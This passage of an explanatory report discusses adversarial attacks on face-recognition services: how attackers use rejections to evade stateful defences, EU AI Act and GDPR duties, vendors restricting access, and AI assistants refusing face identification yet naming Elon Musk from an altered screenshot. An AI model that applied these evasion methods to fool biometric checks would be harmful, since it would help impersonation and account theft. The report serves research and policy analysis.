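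Attackers can adapt to this too. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues used the service's rejections to learn how different successive queries had to be, then adjusted the attack to stay below the limit. Their attacks succeeded nearly every time against defences that had stopped the unadjusted versions. An operator could set a stricter limit, but that could also block honest customers who send similar pictures, such as video frames or photographs taken in a row. The operator also has to store data derived from customers' pictures, which is a privacy risk when the pictures show faces.

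Such a detector would struggle with the attack that generates faces, because Kim and colleagues choose their reference faces in advance. The attacker can send all 100 comparisons at once, and no reference face is a slightly altered copy of another, so the queries contain no series of small changes. Only the victim's photograph repeats, and an operator that rejected repeats would also turn away an ordinary customer checking one person against a list of 100.

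The preliminary comparisons are more conspicuous, since few customers need to compare 100 generated faces with each other. They also make the attack more successful. In one test, Kim and colleagues left out the correction that these comparisons provide when generating male faces to match photographs of women from the varied FairFace collection. Success fell from 13.7% to 0.4% at a threshold of 0.99, but only from 94% to 69% at the default threshold. The attacker can also make the comparisons before choosing a victim and spread them over several weeks.

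### What EU law requires

Kim and colleagues say that hiding scores may violate the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, because both require a right to explanation and companies usually explain results through confidence scores. The AI Act's wording gives this claim little support. Under Article 86, as RGPD's *Article 86* page reproduces it, a person affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system may demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that used the system to make the decision, must provide them. The article doesn't mention scores, and it gives no rights to a customer who is only testing pairs of faces.

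The AI Act's right is explicit, but it is ambiguous whether the GDPR contains one, according to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. The GDPR does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. A bank might well tell a rejected customer how close the face match was, but it could do so after a complaint, in words or in broad bands. The law therefore doesn't seem to require a service to return a precise score for every query.

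According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use adversarial examples or tamper with pretrained components. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or restrict the public release of model weights.

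Many face checks fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, includes remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A system that searches for a face among many is generally covered, and the European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of identifying public figures in media archives. A bank's face login is not covered unless it counts as high-risk for another reason. The duty covers many systems that people try to dodge, but leaves out many where impersonation could let a thief into an account.

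The requirements do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems to have appeared was on quality management, so developers still have no official standard for how much resistance to adversarial examples is enough. Nolte and colleagues' *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* had already identified shortcomings in Article 15 and was meant to help the people writing standards for it.

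Some manufacturers may be able to meet part of the requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act instead, the EU's security law for digital products. The amending regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, restates that a high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Whether such a declaration would involve any test with adversarial examples may depend on the unfinished standards.

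### Choosing the customers

Three large companies have restricted who may use their face recognition, all for reasons other than adversarial attack. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face-recognition software. He objected to its use for mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of human rights. In 2023 IBM took a contract to build a biometric matching system for the British government, and said this was consistent with its commitment.

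Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules. In May 2021 it extended the ban until further notice, and the ban was still in place in 2025. The ban covers comparing faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. Other customers could still open an account and compare faces, as Kim and colleagues did for their attack.

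Microsoft's restrictions are more relevant to attackers because they apply to customers in general. In June 2022 it announced that new customers would have to apply for access to face identification and verification and state their intended use. Existing customers had a year to get approval. It also retired features that guessed emotions, age or gender, saying that experts did not agree on what emotions are and that such features could lead to stereotyping and discrimination. In 2025 it still limited access to approved uses by customers and partners it managed directly, and barred use by US police.

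Vetting of this kind would stop a stranger from opening an account and collecting scores, and would make it easier to trace an approved customer who attacked the service. It would not have stopped the transfer attacks that fooled Microsoft's service in 2020, because the researchers finished their pictures before sending them. Someone who wants to fool a bank can also upload a picture to the bank without being a customer of the company that supplies its face recognition. An attacker kept out by a product's supplier may also be able to collect scores from another service and hope the resulting picture also fools the product.

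Restricting access to these services would especially hinder outside auditors. *Gender Shades*, for example, required access to the services it tested. A company that chooses its customers can also choose who tests its service, unless it sets aside access for independent researchers.

Some AI assistants limit what they answer rather than who can use them. When OpenAI introduced picture analysis in GPT-4 in 2023, it trained the model to refuse most requests to identify people from their faces, mainly to protect privacy. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also refused, so they were left out of the identity test in the 2026 study of CLIP-based attacks. An assistant that never names a face can't misidentify one, and it gives an attacker no answers to learn from. But the refusals also deprive blind people of a useful way to find out who is in a photograph.

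However, the assistants did not always refuse. Both named Elon Musk when the same researchers showed them the altered news screenshot. Refusing to identify people also does not help with other questions, such as whether a historical photograph is genuine.
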